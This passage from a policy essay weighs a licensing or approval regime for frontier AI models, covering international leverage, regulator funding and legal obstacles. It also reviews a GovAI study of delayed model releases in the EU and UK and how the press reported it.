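The Ada Lovelace Institute also proposes requiring sites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to restrict or remove models that prove harmful. This would make a dangerous model harder to find, but it would not delete existing copies or stop people from sharing them elsewhere. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that both platforms are based in the United States and that most open models come from American and Chinese developers. Europe depends on these models but has little influence over their supply, so Washington could use the platforms to control access more easily than Brussels could.

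The FDA has leverage over foreign companies because few of them can do without the American market. The EU could likewise use access to its market as leverage over frontier developers. Britain would find this harder because it lacks both America's direct influence over the AI industry and the EU's power to shape markets (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Their paper, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recommends a regulator with flexible, principles-based rules for the most advanced AI development.

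Requiring approval in one country can also give developers elsewhere an advantage. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it made a capable reasoning model available that no American company could hold back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that this shortened any advantage American developers could gain by withholding their own models. If a regulator keeps an American model off the market for six months and a similar Chinese one is free to download after three, the last three months of the delay may protect hardly anyone.

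The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that countries could recognise one another's approvals and limit trade in models that lack them, but they would first have to agree on what they were approving. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments share a broad approach to frontier AI but disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have blocked legislation before. A shared test would be easier to agree on than a shared approval system, because each country could decide what to do about the results.

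### Who would pay, and who would decide

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that approval can favour large companies. Drug trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which keeps small firms out. Google could absorb such a cost far more easily than Mistral. The institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, but relaxing the sample requirement would weaken the comparison. A government could instead pay for the smaller companies' tests.

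A regulator also needs money and experts of its own. The FDA had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, and companies paid around half of it in fees. AI Now is uneasy about this arrangement because the agency has to report to the companies on how it spends their money. Independent experts are scarce. About a quarter of the FDA's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a recent five-year period, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. An AI regulator would probably have more trouble finding independent experts, since so many of the people who understand frontier models work for their developers.

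American courts would be another obstacle. Until 2024, judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so a developer could now ask a judge to decide afresh whether a vague power to require "assessments" includes a power to name the test. The FDA relied for years on its own belief that it could describe how companies must run their trials, but a new AI regulator should not count on being able to do the same. AI Now advises Congress to spell out what it is delegating.

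### What the study of delayed releases found

Opponents of approval often warn that companies will withhold their models from heavily regulated markets. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's researchers compiled 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared release dates in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

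Of the 375 releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all. The researchers' total of 68 delays and non-releases seems to count a model twice if it was held back in both places, since the percentages work out to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, delaying or withholding about 26% of its models in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

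The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. The chief cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. They attributed nine cases to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Companies do not always explain their decisions, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it, so public sources can understate or overstate the role of regulation.

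Press coverage simplified these findings. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) opens by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules, which goes further than the study does. The headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) correctly separates the two laws. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

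The percentages also don't measure how much each delay mattered, because they count a short wait for a minor model the same as the permanent loss of an important one. Britain had no delays for models that led Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to either market. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

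Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A regulator introducing a compulsory test could reduce delays from slow guidance by publishing the method and deadline well in advance.

The study can't be used to predict the drawbacks of an approval system, because such a system would hold back every model until its review was finished. The FDA usually takes six to ten months to review a new drug after the company has finished its trials. OpenAI released at least two generations of models in less time than that. A common test with no pass mark would be much quicker, since a developer could run it alongside its own tests before release and send in the results without waiting for permission.
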